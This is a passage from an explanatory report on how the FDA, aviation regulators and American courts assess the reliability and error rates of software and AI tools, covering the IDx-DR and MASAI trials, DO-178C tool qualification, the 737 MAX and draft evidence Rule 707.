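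IDx-DR also did worse in clinics than in the laboratory, even though it doesn't work alongside a radiologist whom it might distract. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest three reasons. The laboratory experts had graded the same flat images that the software saw, so neither could detect swelling that shows up only in three dimensions. Novices took the trial's photographs. The trial also included whoever enrolled at the clinics, whereas stored collections tend to contain clearer cases.

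### The MASAI trial

Newer software has done much better in a trial that measured patient outcomes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

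The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which women discover between screening rounds or within two years of their last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
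| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed narrowly. These results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so they do not establish the claim in an ecancer news report that AI support reduced cancers in the years after screening by 12%.

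The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Even if both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, so the interval cancer rate is the better measure of benefit.

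Even without a proven fall in interval cancers, the result is good news for a health service short of radiologists. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work. MASAI tested the software, the radiologists and the rules for dividing the work together, which the early studies of computer-aided detection had not done. Its findings may not carry over to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram and far more healthy women are called back.

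### Weak evidence and the 510(k) route

Critics of 510(k) say that a device can reach patients because it resembles an older one that nobody tested properly. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which recruits patients and then follows them, and only three had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde names reliance on predicates as one cause. An audit of 903 devices, which IntuitionLabs summarises, found no reported clinical performance study for roughly half of them.

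Small losses can also add up along a chain of predicates. If each new device is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, and reviewers accept each gap as negligible, the fifth successor will be ten points less sensitive than the original.

IDx-DR itself later used the route. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared a new version in 2022 after the company ran it on data from the original trial. Its sensitivity was 87.7% and its specificity was 90.1%. This was a fair way to compare the two versions because the reference standard was excellent and the patients were the same. But the data dated from 2017, and a company that tunes its software on old test data, even indirectly, can raise the score without making the software better for new patients.

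Defenders can reply that the strictness of 510(k) depends on the requirements for each type of device. Innolitics also lists AEYE-DS, a rival retinal detector that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2022 under the special controls written for IDx-DR. Those controls require clinical data. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. The FDA, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, says that every device on its list has had "a focused review" of safety and effectiveness. A device without a registered trial may still have been soundly tested for accuracy, and few companies could run a trial the size of MASAI for each product.

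The reply shows that the FDA can require good evidence under 510(k), but the audits suggest that it often does not. Abolishing the route would not solve the problem. Computer-aided detection passed the stricter review but brought no measurable benefit, because the early tests measured whether the software could find cancers, not whether radiologists found more of them with its help.

### Approving updates in advance

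The MASAI trial finished recruiting in December 2022, and its main result appeared more than three years later. A software company may release several new versions in that time. The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same afterwards, and a significant change normally requires a new submission.

In 2018 the FDA had IDx-DR's maker state how large a software change would trigger a new 510(k) review. A predetermined change control plan goes further by letting a company make specified changes without a new review. The company describes each planned change, how it will develop and test the new version, and how the change could affect patients. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025.

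Suppose the maker of software that detects retinal disease expects to support a second camera. Its plan could name the camera, set how many new patients the test must include, and require the lower confidence bound on sensitivity to stay above 80%. If the new version passes, the company can release it. Adding glaucoma detection would fall outside the plan, so the FDA would have to review that change.

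The FDA approves such a plan before the new version exists, so the agency depends on the company to run the test honestly and report failures. Repeated attempts are a particular risk because an inadequate version can pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, ten independent tests give about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

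Few companies have used these plans so far, according to research that IntuitionLabs cites on devices authorised between 2023 and 2025. The plans also cover only changes a company makes on purpose. A detector can become less accurate because a clinic buys a new camera or starts to see different patients, even if nobody changes the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to say whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them.

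## Aircraft software and the tools used to build it

The FDA could judge IDx-DR from a single clinical trial because a screening program can be useful even if it misses some cases. A flight-control program that brought down an airliner once in a million hours would be far too dangerous, yet it could easily go through years of testing without failing. Aviation regulators therefore rely mostly on evidence about how engineers built the software. They apply similar rules to the tools those engineers use, which now include AI coding assistants.

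### One failure in a billion hours

The worse the effects of a failure would be, the less often the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows it to happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion hours) or less, and no single fault may be enough to cause it.

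The figure comes from dividing a goal for the whole aircraft among its possible failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at most once per billion hours. If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 90 million hours, and a failure at that limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening.

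A program does not wear out like a pump. It goes wrong when it meets an input that triggers a bug, but nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, so engineers can treat its failures as random. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take to measure a very low failure rate. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies one failure per ten billion hours on average. A single unit would therefore run for about 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing more units at once shortens the wait in proportion. The FAA's limit is ten times easier to test, because it applies to each hour:

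| Units on test | Average wait at 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight | Average wait at 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 114,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 11,400 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 1,140 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 11.4 years |

A single failure is very weak evidence about a failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 units running continuously.

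Running the software faster than real time would shorten testing, but Butler and Finelli objected that a flight-control program receives at least ten inputs a second and that testers must also work out whether each output is correct. Computing has become much cheaper since then. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reported that one processor core could run a small control algorithm about a million times a second, or 320 times a second if it also checked the answers. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs. For a program as simple as Ashmore's, 100,000 cores could process that many inputs and check the outputs in about 39 days.

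The harder problem is making the simulated flights realistic. A bug that appears once in a billion hours may depend on a rare mixture of weather, sensor faults and pilot actions, and a simulator will miss it if its designers did not think of that mixture. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) argues that the statistics hold only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, not merely a similar one. Some programs, for example, have a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old job but sometimes occurs in the new one, a long record without failures does not show that the program will work in the new job. The paper also describes a program that stopped working properly soon after assessors switched on a GPS jammer, although its developer had assured them that it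 did not depend on GPS.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record supports even when the conditions do match. If a program has run for T hours without a failure, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, its chance of running for another t hours without one is

T ÷ (T + t).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of a million more is 1%. Someone who is confident of a million more after such a test must have been almost as confident before it, because of other evidence such as knowledge of the design.

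### Debugging records and independent versions

Reliability-growth models use a program's debugging history as extra evidence. Engineers run the program until it fails, fix the bug and start again. If failures become rarer, a model extends the trend to estimate the reliability of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli applied this idea to an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target for a ten-hour flight was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted trend, the program would reach that target after 23 fixes, but engineers would have to find each bug before they could fix it, and the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

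Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* why testing improves reliability more slowly as it goes on. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk. In one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In a set of large IBM programs, about a third of the bugs would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running.

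Littlewood's more serious objection is that a fix can introduce a new bug. That bug could do any amount of harm, and the program's history before the fix contains no information about it. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the repair.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification, then use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, each version would fail about once every 12 days, while the system would fail about once in 100 million hours.

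The calculation depends on the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli recount. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers can find the same part of a problem difficult and make the same mistake there, and AI models may share errors too.

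Testers cannot measure these shared failures at the rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that testers could run the system for 100 years and probably see no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low. Separate versions can still be worth having, but engineers cannot use them to prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

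### Assurance levels

Aviation's main substitute for measurement is development assurance, which means controlling and documenting the work so that engineers are likely to find their mistakes. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011.

The process starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways in which each function of the aircraft could fail and classify the worst effect of each failure. This classification determines both the permitted failure rate and, usually, the assurance level of any software that could cause the failure:

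| Severity | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | A | Show that each condition can change the decision it belongs to |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | B | Take every decision both ways |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | C | Run every statement |
| Minor | about 10⁻³ | D | No coverage requirement |
| No safety effect | no limit | E | No coverage requirement |

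DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. They cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and control of changes. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement, so that they can spot missing or unexplained code. Someone other than the author must do the checking for 30 of the objectives at Level A and for five at Level C.

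To see how the coverage rules differ by level, suppose a program may allow reverse thrust only if the left and right landing-gear sensors both detect the aircraft's weight. One test with both sensors on runs the line of code that allows reverse thrust, which is enough for Level C. Level B also requires a test in which the program doesn't allow it. Level A requires a test with only the left sensor on and another with only the right, to show that each sensor can change the result. Engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to see which code the tests have missed.

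Evidence that software is reliable can come from mathematical analysis as well as testing. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes drone software that its developers measured against Level B coverage and also checked with a model checker, a program that searches mathematically for any input that would break a stated safety property. The model checker treated the sensor readings as unknowns instead of trying a few chosen values. This can rule out whole classes of error, but only for the properties that someone has written down.

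### The Boeing 737 MAX

This process depends on classifying hazards correctly. Boeing misclassified the hazard from MCAS, a 737 MAX function that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

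Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. It kept this classification when, during development, it increased the largest single movement that MCAS could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The real crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several conflicting warnings.

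The permitted rate for a major failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one. The ban on single causes also applies only to catastrophic failures, so a design that depended on one sensor was formally acceptable, though the correct classification would have ruled it out. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that an unmodified fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

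A higher software level alone would not have prevented the accidents, because the extra reviews and tests would only have confirmed that MCAS did what its requirements specified. In the terms used earlier, the failure was in validation rather than verification. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event. In 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law that requires manufacturers to clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA issued guidance in 2024 to implement that requirement.

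### Good processes and low failure rates

Even with the right classification, completing all 71 objectives does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has measured how much each objective reduces the failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find a similar gap in IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems. It sets a numerical reliability target for a safety function, but it recommends development methods for the software rather than requiring anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of the target. Ladkin and Littlewood think that demonstrating the software's reliability should be routine, although they know of very few adequate examples.

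Leaving software out of the numbers can also distort other decisions. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, while another part has no backup. The mechanical part fails once in 100 times and the part without a backup once in 100,000. Analysts often assign the software an implausibly low failure rate, so the part without a backup looks like the main risk and engineers try to improve it. If the software actually fails once in 100 times, the pair fails once in 10,000, ten times as often as the part without a backup.

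Defenders of process-based methods cite their record, and Ashmore accepts that the large amount of safety-critical software in use shows that the methods work. The record is good evidence that careful development, backup systems, trained pilots and accident investigation work in combination, but weaker evidence about the software process alone, because no comparable fleet has flown without it. The record also comes from software that engineers wrote line by line from requirements, so it provides little evidence about programs that learn from data.

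Measuring reliability is practical for some safety software. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. About 4,600 realistic demands without a failure would support that target with 99% confidence. Engineers did extensive statistical testing, but only after the regulator had licensed the system. Ashmore adds that some programs have so few possible inputs that engineers can test every one. A reliability standard could require measurement in these cases and keep process evidence for the rest.

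### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers build aircraft software with other software. A faulty compiler can insert a bug into a correct program, and a faulty test program can overlook one. DO-178C requires a tool to go through qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the same condition for tools whose output engineers do not fully check by hand. Tool qualification is the evidence that justifies relying on the output without checking it. A companion standard, DO-330, specifies this evidence at five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

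| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and engineers use the results to skip other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that writes code faces stricter rules because it can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a checking tool can only fail to detect one. At TQL-1, the tool's developer must control its requirements, design, code and tests about as strictly as for Level A software. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to define what the tool should do and show by testing that it does so where they will use it.

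Qualification is expensive, but it saves checking later. The code generator SCADE Suite KCG comes with evidence for TQL-1, so its users can skip reviewing the code it produces from their design models. Aircraft makers rarely qualify compilers. Instead, they run their tests on the compiled program, which checks the compiler as well as the source code.

Under ISO 26262, carmakers first assess whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one through. If it could, they assess how likely someone is to prevent or detect that error. A tool gets the lowest tool confidence level, TCL1, and needs no qualification if it could have no such effect or if detection is very likely. A medium chance of detection gives TCL2, and a low chance gives TCL3.

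For TCL2 and TCL3, acceptable evidence includes a record of successful use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, tests of the tool, and its development to a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions in a car, ISO 26262 favours tests and development to a safety standard over a record of use. Its detection question is a rough version of d, the share of errors that a check catches, but under the standard engineers can estimate the answer by judgement.

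### An AI coding assistant under both standards

Suppose engineers ask an AI assistant to write the reverse-thrust program described above as Level A software. They write the requirements themselves, review every line, derive the tests from the requirements and measure coverage with a separate tool. The assistant has replaced only the drafting, and engineers have checked everything it produced, so it needs no qualification under DO-330. The assistant could introduce an error, but the chance of detecting it is high, so under ISO 26262 it is classified as TCL1 and also needs no qualification.

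This is a reasonable result if the reviews are as good as the standards assume. An assistant can produce code faster than engineers can read it, and its mistakes may look different from the human mistakes reviewers know. Some checks are easy to automate. DO-178C requires a coding standard, and *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used a commercial analysis program to check C++ code from five AI systems against one such standard, MISRA C++. Such a program can find forbidden constructions, but it cannot determine whether the code meets its requirements.

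Suppose the assistant also writes the tests. It misreads the requirement and allows reverse thrust when *either* sensor detects weight. It then writes three tests based on the same misreading. Reverse thrust must work with only the left sensor on, work with only the right sensor on, and stay off with neither on. The program passes all three, and the tests achieve full Level A coverage because they show that each sensor can change the result. A pilot could still deploy reverse thrust with only one side of the aircraft on the ground.

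An engineer who compared the tests with the requirement would notice the mistake, so the assistant would still not need qualification. If the engineers accept both the code and the tests unread, passing the tests is no longer an independent check. The assistant is then producing unverified aircraft software, which calls for TQL-1. Under ISO 26262, its classification is TCL3 because the chance of detecting its errors is low. Asking a different AI model to write the tests would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

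A general-purpose language model is very unlikely to reach TQL-1, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned from data, and nobody can trace them to requirements as DO-330 demands for ordinary code. TQL-5 is more plausible for a narrow use, such as looking for untested requirements in documents with a fixed format. Even then, the user would need to keep the model and its instructions unchanged and test for variation between runs. If the supplier updated the model, the user would have to reassess the evidence.

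Qualifying a simpler tool that checks the assistant's output is usually easier than qualifying the assistant itself. For example, an assistant could write a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a small qualified checker could confirm the proof. This would keep the assistant's mistakes from reaching the aircraft, provided the specification was right. Engineers would still have to write and check the specification themselves, because software can meet its specification and still be unsafe, as the 737 MAX's flight-control software was.

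The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) is applying the same logic to AI tools. It told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. EASA said that people who rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. It did not explain how to do this for a language model. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" as one strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027, but none of the recent publications that EASA described to the conference is devoted to tools.

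Companies are already building AI tools that engineers will have to decide whether to rely on. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI systems. One finalist was Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements. If it misses a requirement and the engineer does not check for omissions, the required work may not get done.

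### European proposals for machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C does not fit machine learning well. A neural network that recognises runways may consist of a short piece of code that multiplies numbers together, and its behaviour depends mostly on its training data. Processing one photograph can run every line of that code, so full code coverage is almost no evidence that the network will recognise a runway in fog.

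EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. They require developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data represents those conditions. The test data must be independent of the training data, since a system can score well on examples it has already seen. Developers must also test how the system copes with unusual inputs and monitor it in service.

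The requirements depend partly on how much authority the AI system has. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The requirements also depend on the possible harm, as they do for ordinary software. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system could be and would not let certified systems keep learning in operation. Developers would instead retrain them offline and release each new version through a controlled process, so that the version in service is the one they tested.

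The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that people must keep all decision-making authority. EASA's approach relies more on testing within defined conditions, though it also requires explanations that suit the user and the task. An explanation can help a pilot notice mistakes, but it does not show how often the system makes them, so a rule based only on explanations would leave out evidence pilots need.

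The proposal is not yet law. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

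The 2025 proposal covers systems that learn from data with or without labelled examples. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA plans to extend it to generative AI later. Until then, the proposed framework does not cover language models, even those that only advise pilots.

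## How courts decide whether to admit a new method

Aviation regulators publish their requirements before engineers rely on a tool, but a court usually considers a new method after somebody has used it, when one side wants a jury to see the result and the other objects. The judge may have no scientific training and learns about the method mostly from experts paid by the two sides. American courts have changed their test for admitting such evidence several times since 1923, but they have never set a maximum error rate.

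### From general acceptance to the judge as gatekeeper

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in 1923 an appeals court agreed because physiologists and psychologists had not generally accepted the test. The requirement that experts in the relevant field generally accept a method became known as the Frye test, and most American courts adopted it.

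The Frye test spares judges from assessing the science themselves. It also keeps out sound methods that are too new to have won wide acceptance, and its result can depend on who counts as a relevant expert. Professional examiners, who earn their living from the lie detector, may accept it while psychologists doubt it. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use a version of the test, and New Jersey's courts applied one to the Alcotest.

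Federal courts abandoned the general-acceptance test in 1993 with the Supreme Court's Daubert decision. Two families had sued the drug company Merrell Dow, claiming that its morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because it was not generally accepted.

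The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was reliable, and the Court suggested five questions. Suppose a patient who lost their sight sues a clinic, and an expert wants to rely on a result from IDx-DR, the retinal screening software. The judge might get these answers:

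| Daubert question | Answer for IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Yes, in a trial at ten primary care practices |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | It missed 25 of 198 cases and raised 65 false alarms among 621 people without the disease |
| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Yes, in 2018 |
| Do standards control how people use it? | Yes, the label specifies the camera and the patients |
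| Do experts generally accept it? | The FDA authorised it, which is some evidence but not a survey of eye specialists |

None of the Daubert questions has a pass mark. The judge decides whether missing one case in eight is good enough for the point in dispute, and may give some questions more weight than others. The new test was not necessarily easier to pass than the old one. When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied it and rejected the families' experts again.

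Many experts rely on experience more than on science. In *Kumho Tire* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must check the reliability of technical and experience-based testimony too, using the Daubert questions where they fit. The case began when a tyre on a minivan blew out, killing one passenger and injuring others. The family's expert inspected the tyre by sight and touch. He believed that misuse, such as driving on an underinflated tyre, leaves at least two of four physical signs, and that without two of them the cause must be a defect. The tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and he conceded that it showed some of the signs to a limited degree. The Court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony because nobody had shown that other experts used his two-sign rule or that any study supported it.

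Trial judges have a lot of freedom in deciding whether to admit a method. Since 1997, appeals courts have overturned these decisions only for an abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about the same method and appeals courts can uphold both rulings.

### What Rule 702 now requires

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, requires that the testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement.

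The Supreme Court had already applied that standard of proof to preliminary questions of admissibility in 1987. But according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting the expert testify and leaving the jury to decide how much to believe.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be, not how often a method may be wrong. Suppose an expert says a method is right 95% of the time, based on one small study. A judge who thinks there is only a 40% chance that the method is reliable enough for its use in the case would exclude the testimony, while a judge who puts the chance at 60% would admit it. Each judge still has to decide what "reliable enough" means.

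The official note to the 2023 amendment is the closest thing to a numerical requirement. Under the note, judges considering forensic testimony should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, but it doesn't specify how low the rate must be. Courts admitted fingerprint comparisons for most of a century before researchers measured how often examiners were wrong.

### Why courts avoid a number

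One reason the rule sets no numerical limit on error rates is that it covers many kinds of expertise. A historian, an accountant and a tyre inspector may all know things that a jury needs, but nobody has measured their error rates. A limit would exclude them or need a long list of exceptions.

The same error rate can also have very different consequences in different cases. Daubert's own example of an error rate came from voice identification. Suppose a voice-matching program detects 90% of true matches and wrongly matches 10% of other people. A match then multiplies the odds that the defendant is the speaker by nine. If the other evidence put the probability at 50%, the match raises it to 90%. But if police found the defendant by running the program on 1,000 people, only one of whom was the speaker, they should expect about 100 false matches, and the chance that this match is right is below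 1%. A court that excluded methods with error rates above 5% would lose useful evidence in the first case, and a court that allowed rates up to 10% would admit nearly worthless evidence in the second.

Judges also expect the trial to expose weak evidence. The other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the jury hears the rest of the evidence. Admitting a method is therefore a weaker endorsement than approving a medical device or qualifying a compiler. This reasoning holds only if the other side has a witness to question and the money and knowledge to attack the method.

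A court could still require a measured error rate without setting a maximum. Judges would then know whether they were admitting a method that is wrong once in 20 uses or once in 2,000. Current law does not require this, so a party can offer an expert whose method has no measured error rate.

### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system. The judge can ask whether the system is reliable, and a lawyer can question the expert about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports on an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

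A party can also offer a tool's output without an expert. A police officer who knows nothing about how a facial recognition program works could run a search and tell the jury whom it identified. Another rule lets a party authenticate a computer record with a written certificate instead of a witness. Authentication can show that a printout came from a particular system, but not that the answer on it is right. An expert who testified to the same answer would have to satisfy Rule 702.

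The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and took comments from August 2025 to February 2026. The published text applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence when a witness testified to it. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". Proskauer gives the committee's example of a malpractice case in which a party offers an AI diagnostic report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

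Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, pointed out that an ordinary computer printout is literally machine-generated. The exemption was also vague. A breath tester measures light and electric current, which sounds simple, but the Alcotest's software could also adjust one measurement towards the other, so judges might disagree about whether the exemption covers it.

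The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. If parties had an official way to introduce AI evidence without an expert, they might decide to save the expert's fee. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this". She also suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of machine-generated evidence.

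Investigators use Cellebrite's software to copy the contents of a phone. Roth told the committee's May 2026 meeting that this is different from using it to work out who a suspect's key contacts are. The software could copy a message wrongly, but only the ranking of contacts is an inference of the kind that an expert would have to defend.

Others wanted Rule 707 to have its own requirements, so that readers would not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms" (testimony for a January hearing, collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee kept the requirements of Rule 702 because an expert often presents AI output, and separate standards would subject that expert's testimony to two tests. Its redraft addresses the translation problem partly in an explanatory note.

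### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions of Rule 707 in May 2026. One always required an expert to establish that the output was reliable. Another went further and also required an expert at trial, so that the other side would have somebody to cross-examine. Members preferred a third version, with these main provisions:

- The party offering the output must show that it meets the same four requirements as expert testimony.
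- The party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof.
- The other side must receive reasonable notice and a fair chance to respond.
- The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps in this way.

The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition excludes emails and faxes, and the committee deleted the exemption for simple instruments. The new term's scope is also unclear, because many forensic programs combine AI with ordinary calculation, as the Department of Justice told the committee.

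The "other proof" in the second provision could be "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error", according to the draft note. The note gives no figure for "low". It expects judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case;
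- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the other side can get access to it;
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

Suppose prosecutors give an AI assistant 40,000 messages from seized phones, and it names one person as the organiser of a fraud. Tests on business emails would not show that it interprets slang between friends correctly. If nobody recorded the exact instructions and model version, the defence could not repeat the analysis. If the supplier's terms prohibit independent testing, the only error rate available may be the supplier's own.

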